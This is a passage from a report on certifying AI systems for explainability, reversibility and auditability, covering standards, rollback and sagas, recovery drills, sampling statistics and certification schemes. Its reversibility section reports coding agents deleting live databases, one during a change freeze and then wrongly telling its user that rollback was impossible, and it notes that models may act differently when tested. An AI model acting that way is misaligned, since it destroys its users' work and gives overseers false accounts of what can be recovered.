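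A justification is not enough when the complaint is about the actual reason for a decision. English courts ask whether an official took irrelevant facts into account, and a letter that gives a sufficient and lawful ground cannot show whether that happened. It also cannot help an investigator who suspects discrimination, or an engineer who has to correct the software. The comparison with the loan officer also works less well here, because people accept that they cannot inspect an officer's mind, but a bank can log which rule its program applied, and a laboratory can change the postcode on a thousand applications and count the refusals.

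So a certifier could offer two different certificates. The first, for justifications, might state that a laboratory took 300 applications that a named version of the software had refused, made the change each letter recommended and ran them again, and that 294 (98 per cent) were then approved. The bank in the example would do badly on this test, because applicants from listed areas whose letters mentioned only their income would be refused again. The second, for rationales, would state that the factors in the letters were the ones the software used. An auditor could check this today for a program with readable rules and good logs. For a language model, the certificate could report only how often the explanations disclosed particular factors that the laboratory had varied.

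## Reversibility and what can be undone

A seller who calls an AI system reversible may mean that a user can click "ignore", which is easy to provide, or that an administrator can restore last night's database. The seller may also mean that nobody will end up worse off once an error is corrected, which is often impossible to guarantee.

### Four functions behind one word

CEN's draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, has separate clauses on disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition. A seller could advertise any of these four functions with the same word. They might work as follows in a benefits office whose software recommends stopping a claimant's payments.

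| Function | What the officer does | What remains to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Disregard | Ignores the recommendation | Nothing, if the software waits for the officer |
| Override | Enters "continue payment" instead | Nothing, if the officer acts before the payment date |
| Reverse | Restarts a payment that the software stopped last week | The missed payment, and the consequences of going without it |
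| Safe state transition | Halts the software so that it makes no more decisions | Every wrong decision it has already made |

Disregarding or overriding a system's output prevents it from taking effect. If the software stops payments by itself overnight, the officer who arrives in the morning can only reverse that decision.

The EU AI Act joins the first three functions with "or" and covers halting the system "in a safe state" separately (European Commission, *Article 14*). A provider could therefore argue that an "ignore" button is enough. A standard that required all four functions would make that argument harder, because an assessor could ask to see each one work.

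### Taking control of a running system

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), known as TS 8200, defines controllability as the property that lets a controller, either a person or another external agent, intervene in a system's functioning. The system has to show the controller what state it is in, and accept and carry out instructions that move it to another state, such as a halt.

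A state is a stage of operation, such as "deciding claims", "waiting for approval" or "halted". ISO/IEC recommends that each state last long enough to be tested, that qualified people be able to observe it, and that a defined set of operations lead into it. Designers should identify the target of each transition in advance and test whether the system reaches it. If a transition fails, the system can return to its original state, for instance through a reset, and try again.

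Control may also have to be transferred before anyone can give an instruction. One controller releases a set of control points, such as switches or software functions, and another takes them over. During the handover, both the system and the person taking over may be in an uncertain state. ISO/IEC defines the cost of control as the resources spent, including time and energy, together with any external effects, and has parallel clauses on the cost of transferring control. Suppose the benefits software wrongly stops 600 payments an hour and an officer needs ten minutes to log in and take over. The software would wrongly stop 100 payments in that time. A certifier could measure how long the handover takes.

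ISO/IEC intends TS 8200 mainly as guidance, although the document has a clause of requirements and others on verification and validation. TS 8200 covers control over AI systems and warns that people cannot always restore a system's surroundings to their original state. In one example, a credit system blocks a loan because it wrongly predicts that the applicant won't repay. This failure doesn't mean that the system has entered an unsafe state. Benefits software could likewise halt in a way its engineers consider safe without restoring any of the payments it had wrongly stopped.

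### Strict reversal and compensation

Write *s* for the state before an action *a*, and *a*(*s*) for the state afterwards. Strict reversal requires a later action *b* such that

*b*(*a*(*s*)) = *s*.

Whether such a *b* exists depends on what information survives. Emptying a table of 100 claimants leaves the same empty table as emptying one of 200. Here *a*(*s*₁) = *a*(*s*₂) although *s*₁ and *s*₂ differ, so no *b* that works from the empty table alone can restore both. A saved copy makes restoration possible because it keeps the two states distinct after the deletion.

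*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the same inverse must work from every starting state. One of its examples is setting a flag, which is undone by unsetting it. But if the flag was already set, unsetting it does not restore the original state, so even this simple undo needs a record of the previous value.

Compensation is for actions without an exact inverse. A later action *c* leads to a state *c*(*a*(*s*)) that differs from *s* but is acceptable, as when a traveller cancels a ticket and pays a fee. For Zhai and colleagues, the state must be acceptable under the user's revised instructions. For Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, it must be acceptable to the principal, the party whose authority and means of recovery are under assessment. Neither definition requires it to be acceptable to the person who suffered the effect.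 A bank may consider an apology and €50 acceptable compensation for wrongly blocking a card, but the customer who was stranded at a petrol station may disagree. Anyone who claims that an action can be compensated should therefore specify who decides what is acceptable.

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration:

1. Someone has recorded the prior state in full.
2. The principal can already write that state back without another person's intervention.
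3. No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Whether the third condition holds depends on where the assessor draws the boundary of *s*. Restarting a payment may restore *s* exactly if *s* covers only the office's database, but it does not if *s* includes the claimant's bank balance and what her landlord knows about her.

Reversal is harder still when a colleague makes a change *u* after the agent's action, which takes the state to *u*(*a*(*s*)). Returning to *s* would erase the colleague's work, so the right target is *u*(*s*), the state that the colleague's change would have produced on its own. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files. Restoring a copy of the whole file erased the colleague's later edit every time. A procedure that merged the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when the two had changed separate paragraphs. When both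 had changed the same line, it left the file as it was for a person to resolve. A test that checks only whether the original text has come back would pass the method that erased the colleague's edit.

### Rollback, sagas and backups

Databases can undo changes exactly, but usually only for a very short time. A transaction groups changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If a bank's computer fails after debiting one account but before crediting another, the database rolls back the debit. Once a transaction commits, its changes are permanent and an ordinary rollback is no longer possible. Waghmare and Sufi ran into this limit with a tool that lets agents update a database. Each update committed before the tool reported back, so a later rollback command had no open transaction to undo.

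A task that takes hours can't practically run as one transaction, because the database might have to lock the data throughout. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting such tasks into a series of short transactions, each with a compensating transaction, and called the series a saga. Suppose a travel agency books a flight and a hotel but then can't find a car. The saga cancels the hotel and then the flight. It works backwards because later steps can depend on earlier ones. The customer may still lose a cancellation fee, so the saga compensates for the bookings without strictly reversing them.

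The usual remedy for lost data is a backup, and engineers set two targets for recovery. The recovery-time target is the longest acceptable wait before the service works again. The recovery-point target is the largest acceptable gap between the last recoverable state and the failure. With a backup every midnight, an accident at 6 p.m. destroys 18 hours of work, however quickly staff restore the rest, and an accident at a random time destroys 12 hours of work on average. The length of time the organisation keeps its backups also matters. If it keeps them for seven days and notices a corrupted record ten days after it was corrupted, every remaining copy contains the corruption.

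Setting a recovery target doesn't guarantee a recovery. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a platform for software developers, accidentally wiped the company's main database. Several of its backup systems then turned out to be unusable, as Tokar (2026) recounts in *A Backup You Haven't Restored Is Just a Hypothesis*. GitLab was able to recover because it had a snapshot from six hours earlier in its staging environment, where developers try out changes.

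Restoring a backup can delete other backups. The hosting company Railway lets customers restore a snapshot or return the database to any moment within an archived period. Restoring a snapshot removes all the backups made after it, so a customer who goes back too far cannot then choose a later one, although Railway keeps the storage volume that the restored one replaces.

### One agent, four actions

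Suppose an AI agent at an online shop handles a complaint about a faulty blood pressure monitor. It edits the customer's file, refunds €80, sends an email, and deletes two records it takes for duplicates. An hour later, the shop discovers that the agent had the wrong customer.

| Action | Classification | What it depends on | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits a file | Strictly reversible | A full copy, and nobody having acted on the edit | Have a colleague make a later edit, undo the agent's edit, and check that the colleague's remains |
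| Issues a refund | Compensable once the money has gone out | Whether the recipient still has the money and cooperates | Cancel pending refunds in a test account; for completed ones, count how much the shop recovered in past cases |
| Sends an email | Irreversible once delivered, though a correction may compensate | The content, and any delay before sending | Cancel messages at different moments during the delay and check that none arrive |
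| Deletes records | Strictly reversible with a full copy, irreversible without one | The age of the copy and how long the shop keeps it | Delete test records, restore them and compare every field |

Researchers disagree about how to classify sending an email. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable because the sender can follow up with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi call any intended delivery of content to outsiders irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Which view is more useful depends on the harm. A correction can largely repair the harm from an email that gives the wrong collection time, but it can't make a stranger forget that a customer has high blood pressure.

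The shop also has to undo the actions as a set. If it takes back the €80 but doesn't correct the email, the recipient still has written confirmation of a refund that was reversed. Resetting the agent isn't enough. Zhai and colleagues distinguish between an agent's context, which its operator can always cut back to an earlier point, and its effects on the world. If the operator cuts the context back to the moment before the refund, the agent has no record of having paid and might pay again. Waghmare and Sufi cite a system called ACRFence, which records irreversible effects to limit such repetition.

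Some deletions should be permanent. A customer who asks a shop to erase her data would object if the shop could restore it years later, so a time limit on undoing deletions can also protect people.

### A payment stopped by mistake

Suppose the benefits office's software wrongly stops a claimant's monthly payment of €900 in January. She falls behind on her rent, and her landlord evicts her in July. In mid-September an officer finds the error, restarts the payments and sends her the nine she missed, €8,100 in total.

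The office has reversed the output, and its database again lists her as entitled. The back-payment compensates her for the lost income, and the office could add interest and any fees she had to pay. But another family now lives in her flat, and the office has no authority over them or the landlord. Money also cannot undo the months her children spent in temporary accommodation. If the officer had found the error within a few days of the first missed payment, a same-day transfer might have kept the family in the flat.

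The office can also change the process so that its mistakes are easier to repair. It could keep paying for a month after the software recommends a stop, while the claimant has a chance to object. Suppose the software recommends stopping 1,000 payments of €900 and is wrong about 50 of them. The delay would send €855,000 to the 950 people who aren't entitled to it, and the office could recover only part of this. The other 50 would have a month to correct the mistake before they lost their income, which may cause harm that can't be undone. Whether this protection is worth the money is a political decision.

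### What organisations recovered after agents deleted data

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database during a freeze meant to prevent all changes. The data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. In a post reproduced by the news site LatestLY, Lemkin reported that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." A description of the rollback feature quoted in The Stack, a technology publication, includes database changes. The agent was wrong about what was recoverable, so a buyer should not treat a model's assurance that an action is reversible, or irreversible, as evidence.

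An incident in April 2026 shows how much the way data is deleted can matter. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, whose software serves car rental companies. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the agent was working in a staging environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The deletion took about nine seconds, and three months of reservations disappeared.

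Railway hosted the database, and its dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo such a deletion. The agent instead used a programming interface where deletion was immediate and could not be undone, as Railway's Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The deletion also made the backups look unavailable. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, Railway's first replies indicated that the data could not be recovered. But the company also kept off-site copies for disasters, and it restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive stepping in.

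By Leib's account, the disruption lasted 30 hours. Railway could truthfully advertise a recovery time of 30 minutes, but PocketOS's customers waited far longer. Advertised recovery times should be measured from the deletion. The recovery also fails Waghmare and Sufi's second condition, because PocketOS could not restore the data without Railway's help. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions through the programming interface now have the same 48-hour delay as those in the dashboard.

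Recovery was less complete in July 2026, when an agent running Claude Opus 5 reset all 22 tables of a developer's personal web project. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), relates the developer's account from Reddit. The agent ran a command that compares versions of a database's structure, but gave it the live database as the scratch copy, which the tool empties before comparing. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources but still had to rebuild the site and refill the database. An assessor who classified commands by name would probably have classed this one as harmless.

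Some losses can't be restored from a backup. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware, October 2026) described the loss of a finished season of the Swedish version of *The Challenge*. Unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent had deleted it, while the broadcaster TV4 blamed human error. The backup system had also failed, so the producers had to recut the season from the raw footage.

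### Research on undo for agents

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, about 6 per cent. That count includes mechanisms for reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. The last kind was the rarest. The survey also notes that when an agent acts, it has to record the information needed for a later rollback.

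Some designs apply sagas to agents. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, a system that generates a compensating action for each step when it plans a task and runs these actions in reverse order if the task fails. Another system, STRATUS, has a separate undo agent that keeps a stack of executed actions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rollback as returning to an earlier checkpoint and, "if available", compensating for effects that have already occurred. An agent with a rollback function can therefore still leave behind effects for which nobody has supplied a compensating action.

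Zhai and colleagues studied what happens when a user changes the instructions halfway through a task. Their method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, goes back to just before it, undoes what it can and replans the rest. In 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3 on simulated tasks such as planning an event, the results were about as good as those from starting over, and the agent wasted 14.6 times fewer completed steps. The tools were simulated and came with labels for how reversible they were, so the experiment does not show how often undo works in real software. The published algorithm undoes steps in the order the agent took them, whereas a saga undoes them in reverse. With real tools this could fail. For example, if the agent had created a folder and then put a file in it, the system might refuse to delete the folder because it wasn't empty.

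If an agent has taken an irreversible action that conflicts with what the user now wants, neither a better plan nor a better model can fully satisfy the user. Only different tools can help, such as a payment service with a cancellation period. This theoretical result follows almost directly from the definitions, but it means that a certificate of reversibility should list the tools an agent can use and should lapse when someone adds another.

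Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 servers that connect AI agents to other software. They labelled 333 as having no effect on the outside world, which leaves 203 that change something.

| Draft label | Tools | Share of the 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Restorable | 31 | 15% |
| Compensable | 18 | 9% |
| Hard to recover | 39 | 19% |
| Irreversible | 115 | 57% |

Zhai and colleagues propose a "reversibility ratio", the share of an agent's tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse. An agent with all 536 tools would score 68 per cent, because most of them only read information. Advertising that figure would mislead buyers, who care about the tools that change things.

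The labels are uncertain. With help from an AI system, Sufi reviewed a sample that included all 31 tools labelled restorable, but rated only two tools that way. Across the 148 rated tools, Sufi's ratings matched the draft labels only about half the time, and most of the rest were more severe than the draft. The review shows how much a label depends on assumptions, such as whether an outsider might see a change, though it was not an independent check. The same action can also have different results in different software. When the researchers closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a simple text box, reopening the tab restored the text in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari.

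When an action can't be undone, software can ask a person for approval first. Waghmare and Sufi applied this kind of check to 1,209 recorded runs that involved no attack, and it would have asked for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. These requests protect users only if they read them carefully. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that users may have less incentive to monitor their agents when a good undo function is available.

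### What a recovery drill can test

A drill can test a reversal claim if the tester can inspect the state before the action and after the recovery. This method works for files, databases, pending payments and delayed emails, as well as for disregarding or overriding an output and halting the system. The tester should let other people keep working during the drill, time the recovery from when the error occurs, and have the usual staff do the recovery with their normal access. The tester should report how much of the original state was restored, how long it took and whether later work was preserved.

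Suppose testers make the benefits software wrongly stop 59 payments to test accounts, at different times and for different kinds of claim, and the staff restore all 59 within two working days. If the trials are independent, the office can be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is at least 95 per cent, because a system with a rate of exactly 95 per cent would pass all 59 trials less than 5 per cent of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049). A single failure among the 59 would reduce that confidence to below 95 per cent.

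Reviewers in a drill know there is an error to repair, but in practice they may not notice one until the time limit has passed. If they notice 60 per cent of wrongful stops in time and can restore 98 per cent of those, the office reverses only about 59 per cent of its errors. A certificate should report both rates, and the detection rate has to come from real cases or a seeded-error test.

Drills are less useful once an effect has reached people outside the organisation. Testers can check that the office sends a back-payment within two days or that the shop sends a correction, and they can learn from past cases how often customers returned a mistaken refund. But they cannot tell in advance whether a landlord will wait or a stranger will keep a secret, and physical injury may have no remedy. For these effects, a certifier can verify only a promise of compensation, which should specify who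 pays, how much and by when.

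## What an auditor can establish about an AI system

A recovery drill works only if the company gives the auditor access to its systems, and most tests of reviewability and explainability need similar access. Outsiders rarely have a right to it. Even the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models before their release, has no legal power to make companies share them and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. A private certifier has more leverage over its clients because it can withhold the certificate.

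### Queries, logs and the model itself

An auditor who can only send queries, as a customer would, has to make up her own test cases. She can submit the same loan application with two different postcodes and see whether the decision changes, but she can't find out how often real applicants get a misleading refusal letter. She also has to take the company's word that the version she is testing is the one its customers use.

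Logs and documents cover real decisions, but the company keeps them. To check that a log is complete, the auditor can put test cases through the live service and then look for them in the log. The log also has to be detailed enough. Under a draft procedure from HITRUST, an American body that certifies information security, the assessor checks that the organisation logs all inputs and outputs, including the exact input and when the user entered it.

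An auditor with a copy of the model can run as many cases as her time and budget allow, rerun a past decision and use interpretability tools. But the model is only part of the product. The provider's standing instructions to the model, the databases it draws on and the screens staff see can also affect a decision.

| Access | Reviewability | Explainability | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether a user can see the inputs and override the output | Whether changing a stated factor changes the decision | Whether "cancel" works on a test account |
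| Logs and documents | Whether an outsider can reconstruct past decisions, and how often reviewers overrode the system | Whether letters cite a factor that the program recorded using | How many past errors staff repaired, and how quickly |
| The model itself | Whether the old version reproduces an old decision | Some evidence of whether a factor played a part | Very little |

An auditor assessing whether a system is reviewable and reversible can often learn more from its logs than from the model. The developer may be unable to supply those logs, though, because the records of who reviewed what usually belong to its customers.

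Under ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), known as ISO/IEC 42006, the certifier must ask the client before the audit whether any information, such as source code or raw data, is too confidential to show. If the certifier decides that it can't audit the management system adequately without that information, the audit can't go ahead until the client grants access. This rule is reasonable, but it relies on the certifier's judgement. ISO/IEC 42006 also adds two items to what a certificate must contain, but neither is a note of what the client withheld, which a buyer would find useful.

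A company can make a system give auditors acceptable explanations while giving customers worse ones. Some models may also recognize signs of a test and behave differently as a result. Results from made-up cases are therefore more convincing if they match those from a random sample of logged decisions.

### How many decisions to check

Suppose an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen refusal letters and finds none that are misleading. The bank may still send some. If a share *p* of all its letters is misleading, the chance that *n* random letters include none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95 per cent confidence, the highest rate compatible with her result is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

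(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Decisions checked, with no failures | The failure rate is probably below | Working time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 5 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 500 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5,000 hours |

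The amount of work in an audit depends on what the auditor is checking. If a program has readable rules and good logs, software can compare every letter with the rule that applied, so the auditor does not need to sample. Deciding whether a competent person could reconstruct a decision takes human time, so auditors can usually check only a sample, and a certificate of reviewability will seldom support a claimed failure rate much below 1 per cent.

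A test that allows no failures will often reject systems that meet the required limit. If the limit is 1 per cent, a system with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 300 decisions without a failure. Even at a rate of 0.1 per cent, it would fail the test about one time in four. If the auditor checks about 475 decisions instead, she can find one failure and still conclude that the rate is below 1 per cent.

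Letting a company retake the test makes it too easy to pass. A system that fails in exactly 1 per cent of cases has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through a 300-case test without a failure, but about a 40 per cent chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. The certificate should therefore state how many attempts the company made. If the auditor notices only four in five failures, a clean sample of 300 supports an upper limit of 1.25 per cent on the failure rate, rather than 1 per cent.

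The rule of three applies only to a random sample from a complete list of decisions, not to 300 cases that the company picked. Even a random sample may contain too few people from a small group. If 2 per cent of the bank's refused applicants are self-employed, a sample of 300 will include about six of them. If all six letters are good, the auditor can conclude only that the failure rate for the self-employed is probably below 39 per cent. An auditor worried about a particular group has to sample it separately.

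### When an update ends a certificate

Strictly speaking, a test result applies only to the version the auditor tested. But if every change ended the certificate, a provider could keep its certificate for years by leaving faults alone, and would hardly ever have a valid one if it fixed them quickly.

Whether a change to an AI system matters depends on the claim being certified. A redesigned screen can affect how many errors reviewers notice, even if the model stays the same. A new tool can let an agent do things that nobody can undo. New standing instructions can change a language model's explanations as much as a new model would. A certificate tied only to "version 4.2 of the model" could remain formally valid through all three changes.

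After an update, the auditor can save work by comparing the new version with the certified one. Suppose the original test supported a failure rate below 1 per cent. She runs 300 new random cases through both versions, and the two results match in every case. By the rule of three, the update has probably changed fewer than 1 per cent of results. The new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the result has changed, so its failure rate is probably below 2 per cent. Each estimate has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so confidence in the 2 per cent figure is at least 90 per cent.

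The auditor should always compare a new version with the certified version, so the provider has to keep a copy of the certified one. If she compared each monthly update only with the one before it, the upper limits on the failure rate would add up, and a year of comparisons with no failures would support only the claim that the rate is 13 per cent or less. The method works best for decisions such as approve or refuse. With free text, two versions may word the same explanation differently, and someone has to judge whether the difference matters.

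Certification schemes can also retest at fixed intervals. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) runs AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. According to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from Fin, a vendor with a certified agent, the certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only if the agent undergoes technical tests at least every three months. Surveillance audits under ISO/IEC 42001 are yearly. Even with quarterly tests, a vendor that releases a new version every month would release two out of three versions untested.

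Developers can instead test a system each time it changes. *AI Assessment in Practice*, by Forster, Schilling and colleagues, describes software that starts a new round of training and evaluation whenever developers change a model's source code or data. This closes the gap between tests for developers who build their own models. It wouldn't detect a change that an outside supplier made to a model behind an online service, because the developer's code and data would stay the same.

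### Single products and configurable platforms

A test shows how a system performed on particular data under particular conditions. In *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, Crick (2026) notes that customers may use the same system with different data, in different workflows and with different degrees of human oversight. Crick was writing about a call for evidence from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, which has set up a Centre for AI Measurement and was still deciding which testing problems to tackle first.

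For a product with one purpose, the certifier can define the conditions in advance. Forster and colleagues use an operational design domain, the set of conditions under which a system can work safely and effectively. They divide possible inputs into regular cases, cases with larger disturbances, and cases outside the domain. For software that classifies skin lesions, these might be a clear photograph, a blurred one, and a photograph of a tattoo. The certifier can test each group separately and state on the certificate which photographs the results apply to.

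A platform that customers configure does not run under a single set of conditions. Ten on/off settings produce 1,024 combinations, and checking 300 decisions for each would take 307,200 checks. Customers may also write their own instructions and connect their own databases, so in practice nobody can list all the configurations.

The certifier can still test functions that work the same way in every configuration, for instance by checking that no customer can switch off the event log. Explanations and human review need a separate test at each customer, at least where the stakes are high. AIUC recommends something similar in a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. For AI uses that a financial institution considers material or high-risk, AIUC wants a documented conclusion about the specific deployment, which the institution would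 update as appropriate. However, the customer has to organise and pay for this work, which it may have bought a certified platform to avoid.

### What certifiers have to know

ISO/IEC 42006 sets minimum qualifications for auditors who certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. Each auditor needs an education equivalent to university level, four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least a year of experience with AI systems, and 24 hours of relevant training. Within the past five years, the auditor must also have audited management systems for at least ten days or completed at least three such audits.

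The team as a whole, though not every member, must understand machine learning, risk assessment, data quality and bias, and be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the relevant part of the management system. The certifier can't outsource the work to another body.

The standard normally requires an audit team leader to have experience of ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Because experienced auditors are scarce in such a new field, it allows three information-security audits to count instead until the end of 2027. A leader with that background will know how to examine access controls and incident records, but may never have assessed how a company deals with a biased model.

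The competence rules in ISO/IEC 42006 don't mention experiments with people, so an auditor could meet every requirement of the standard without knowing how to run a seeded-error test. This hardly matters for a management-system audit, which doesn't require one, but it would be a serious problem if the same certifiers began to offer certificates of reviewability.

The standard also bars certifiers from advising their clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, from carrying out their clients' internal audits, and from recommending specific solutions. Certifiers may point out something that could be improved, but not say how to improve it.

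Every management-system certificate must also state that it doesn't authorise the holder to label products, processes or services. A mark on a product requires a separate scheme under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, although that scheme can take the management-system certificate into account to avoid repeating tests.

There is less international guidance on designing schemes for AI systems themselves. ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2026) is meant to fill this gap, but it was still a draft, open for comment until 3 November 2026. Meanwhile, scheme owners have decided for themselves what to test and what counts as a pass.

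### Schemes that assess AI systems

#### AIUC-1

AIUC accredits the outside auditors for AIUC-1. They examine the vendor's policies, processes and controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests. One of the auditors is the British Standards Institution (BSI), whose *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes the technical part as adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor largely decides what the certificate will cover.

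According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, the process usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC first looks for gaps in the vendor's policies and safeguards, then works with the vendor to close them, and then runs its tests. Helping the vendor close gaps may well make the agent safer, but ISO/IEC 42006 would prohibit a certifier of management systems from giving a client such help.

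Human review gets much less attention than security in AIUC-1. A system that flags high-risk outputs for human review is optional, according to *Flag high risk outputs* in the copy of the requirements on the compliance site myctrl.tools. The typical evidence for it includes a policy that defines which outputs are high-risk. Logging is mandatory, but a vendor can typically demonstrate it with a screenshot of the logging code or some sample entries, according to another page on myctrl.tools. For explanations, the vendor keeps interpretability reports and similar documents on its major systems, as CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* explains. AIUC revises the standard every quarter, so these details may change.

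A vendor could provide all of this evidence even if its reviewers missed most errors and its explanations were wrong. HITRUST's draft is somewhat stricter about review, because the assessor examines the application itself, using a sample where possible, to confirm that a person can evaluate its outputs and intervene. This shows that the function exists, but not how well anyone uses it.

#### BSI's three schemes

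In October 2026, BSI launched assurance schemes for high-risk biometric systems, large language model performance and product risk management, as Singal (2026) reported in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*.

The biometrics scheme has the firmest legal basis. In March 2026, the Dutch accreditation body temporarily accredited BSI to assess systems that identify people at a distance, infer their emotions or sort them into categories. The assessment follows the EU AI Act, so it must cover human oversight under Article 14. But without a cited standard for that article, the assessor has no agreed threshold for how well the overseers must perform.

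The language-model scheme tests a model after a company has adapted it for its own use. BSI promises testing against "defined, measurable criteria" in its *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models*, which mentions accuracy, relevance, safety and reliability. It doesn't give a pass mark or mention any test of explanations, human review or reversal. The risk-management scheme assesses how a company identifies and controls the risks of its product, so the evidence is likely to be mostly documents.

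BSI's older testing service, AI Performance, shows how such an assessment can work. One client, iVolution, sells an AI "board member" that gives company boards information for their decisions. It wanted independent assurance that its advertised performance figures were accurate, and BSI gave it a letter of confirmation. Another client, Corsight, makes face-recognition software. BSI tested the software on controlled datasets, checked it for bias, examined how well it handled poor data, and looked at how the company governs it, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight facial intelligence earns AI trust mark from independent UK standards body*.

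In both cases BSI checked the company's own claims, much as a verifier would under ISO/IEC 17029. This approach would suit a specific claim about explanations, such as the share of refusal letters whose advice turns out to be correct. But a company that knows its explanations are poor is unlikely to make such a claim. The buyer therefore has to check which claims BSI confirmed and which are missing.

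Other certifiers' product certificates need the same careful reading. The German testing company TÜV SÜD (2025) offers a voluntary certificate that an AI product meets "some or all" of the AI Act's general technical requirements, so two products could hold it without having passed any of the same checks.

#### IEEE CertifAIEd

The engineering association IEEE has written certification criteria on ethical transparency for its CertifAIEd programme. They are not an IEEE standard, and the public document covers only the first of three levels of detail. An assessor scores the evidence for each goal from 1 to 5. A score of 3, "meets baseline requirements", is usually a pass, though elements with a particularly strong risk may need a higher score. The assessor still has to judge what meeting the baseline means.

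Several of the criteria directly concern review. The system has to log its behaviour for every input and regularly send the logs to a central server for audit, which is more specific than anything in ISO/IEC 42001. Users must also be able to challenge a decision "effectively and efficiently". The evidence for this is a mechanism for challenging decisions. A benefits office with an online appeal form would have such a mechanism, even if no claimant had ever won an appeal. A better test would be to count how many justified appeals succeeded and how long they took.

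The requirement closest to reversal is that the system must take corrective action when its behaviour deviates from what the designers intended. The evidence for this includes a user manual that describes the deviations and the corrective actions, which the assessor can read without seeing a correction carried out.

#### CertAInty

The Swiss scheme CertAInty, which Forster and colleagues developed with the certification company CertX, goes furthest in connecting requirements to technical tests. They turned 38 standards, laws and guidance documents into 139 objectives, with 260 ways of meeting them, and identified 95 methods for testing models.

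The applicant defines the performance measures and expected results, and must justify these choices. The certifier then assesses the system and can run its own tests. Letting applicants set their own targets makes sense for a scheme that covers many kinds of product, but it means two certified products may have met very different targets, so a buyer needs to see the targets as well as the certificate.

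The scheme has 105 ways of complying with its 36 reliability objectives, but only 65 for its 62 human oversight objectives. Forster and colleagues acknowledge that this is because oversight depends on how people interact with a system, which is hard to test automatically, and because established methods and measures are lacking.

The requirements for explanations are more thorough. The applicant must document and justify its methods of explanation, and evaluate them both statistically and with human reviewers. A system that uses a decision tree, a model that reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, can give a rationale in ISO/IEC's sense by listing the branches it followed.

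The scheme's suggestion for linear models is weaker. These models multiply each input by a fixed weight and add up the results. After putting the inputs on a common scale, the developer can name the one with the largest weight as the most relevant to a decision. But the weights are the same for every applicant. Suppose income has a weight of 3 and debt has a weight of 2. If an applicant has average income, which counts as 0 on the common scale, and a debt score of 2, income contributes 3 × 0 = 0 and debt contributes 2 × 2 = 4, yet the developer would name income. A certifier could find this mistake by changing one input at a time.

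Forster and colleagues tried out their methods on two image-based systems with narrow tasks, one that classifies skin lesions and one that detects vehicles on construction sites. They expect language models to need new requirements and methods, because the models' outputs depend on context and are hard to predict.

#### A self-assessment with the Fraunhofer catalogue

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) describe an assessment from start to finish in unusual detail. They rebuilt a system from an art installation in which a film changes in response to a viewer's facial expressions, then assessed it themselves using a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation.

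The original system's documents reported its accuracy. The rebuilt version, choosing between four emotions, got about 54 per cent of faces right. Technical testing found a problem that could not be seen from the accuracy figure. The model was barely more confident in its answers than in the alternatives. Its average confidence in its answer was about 27 per cent, and an even spread over four options would give 25 per cent. Its entropy, which measures how evenly it spread its confidence, was 1.38, close to the four-option maximum of ln 4, or about 1.39.

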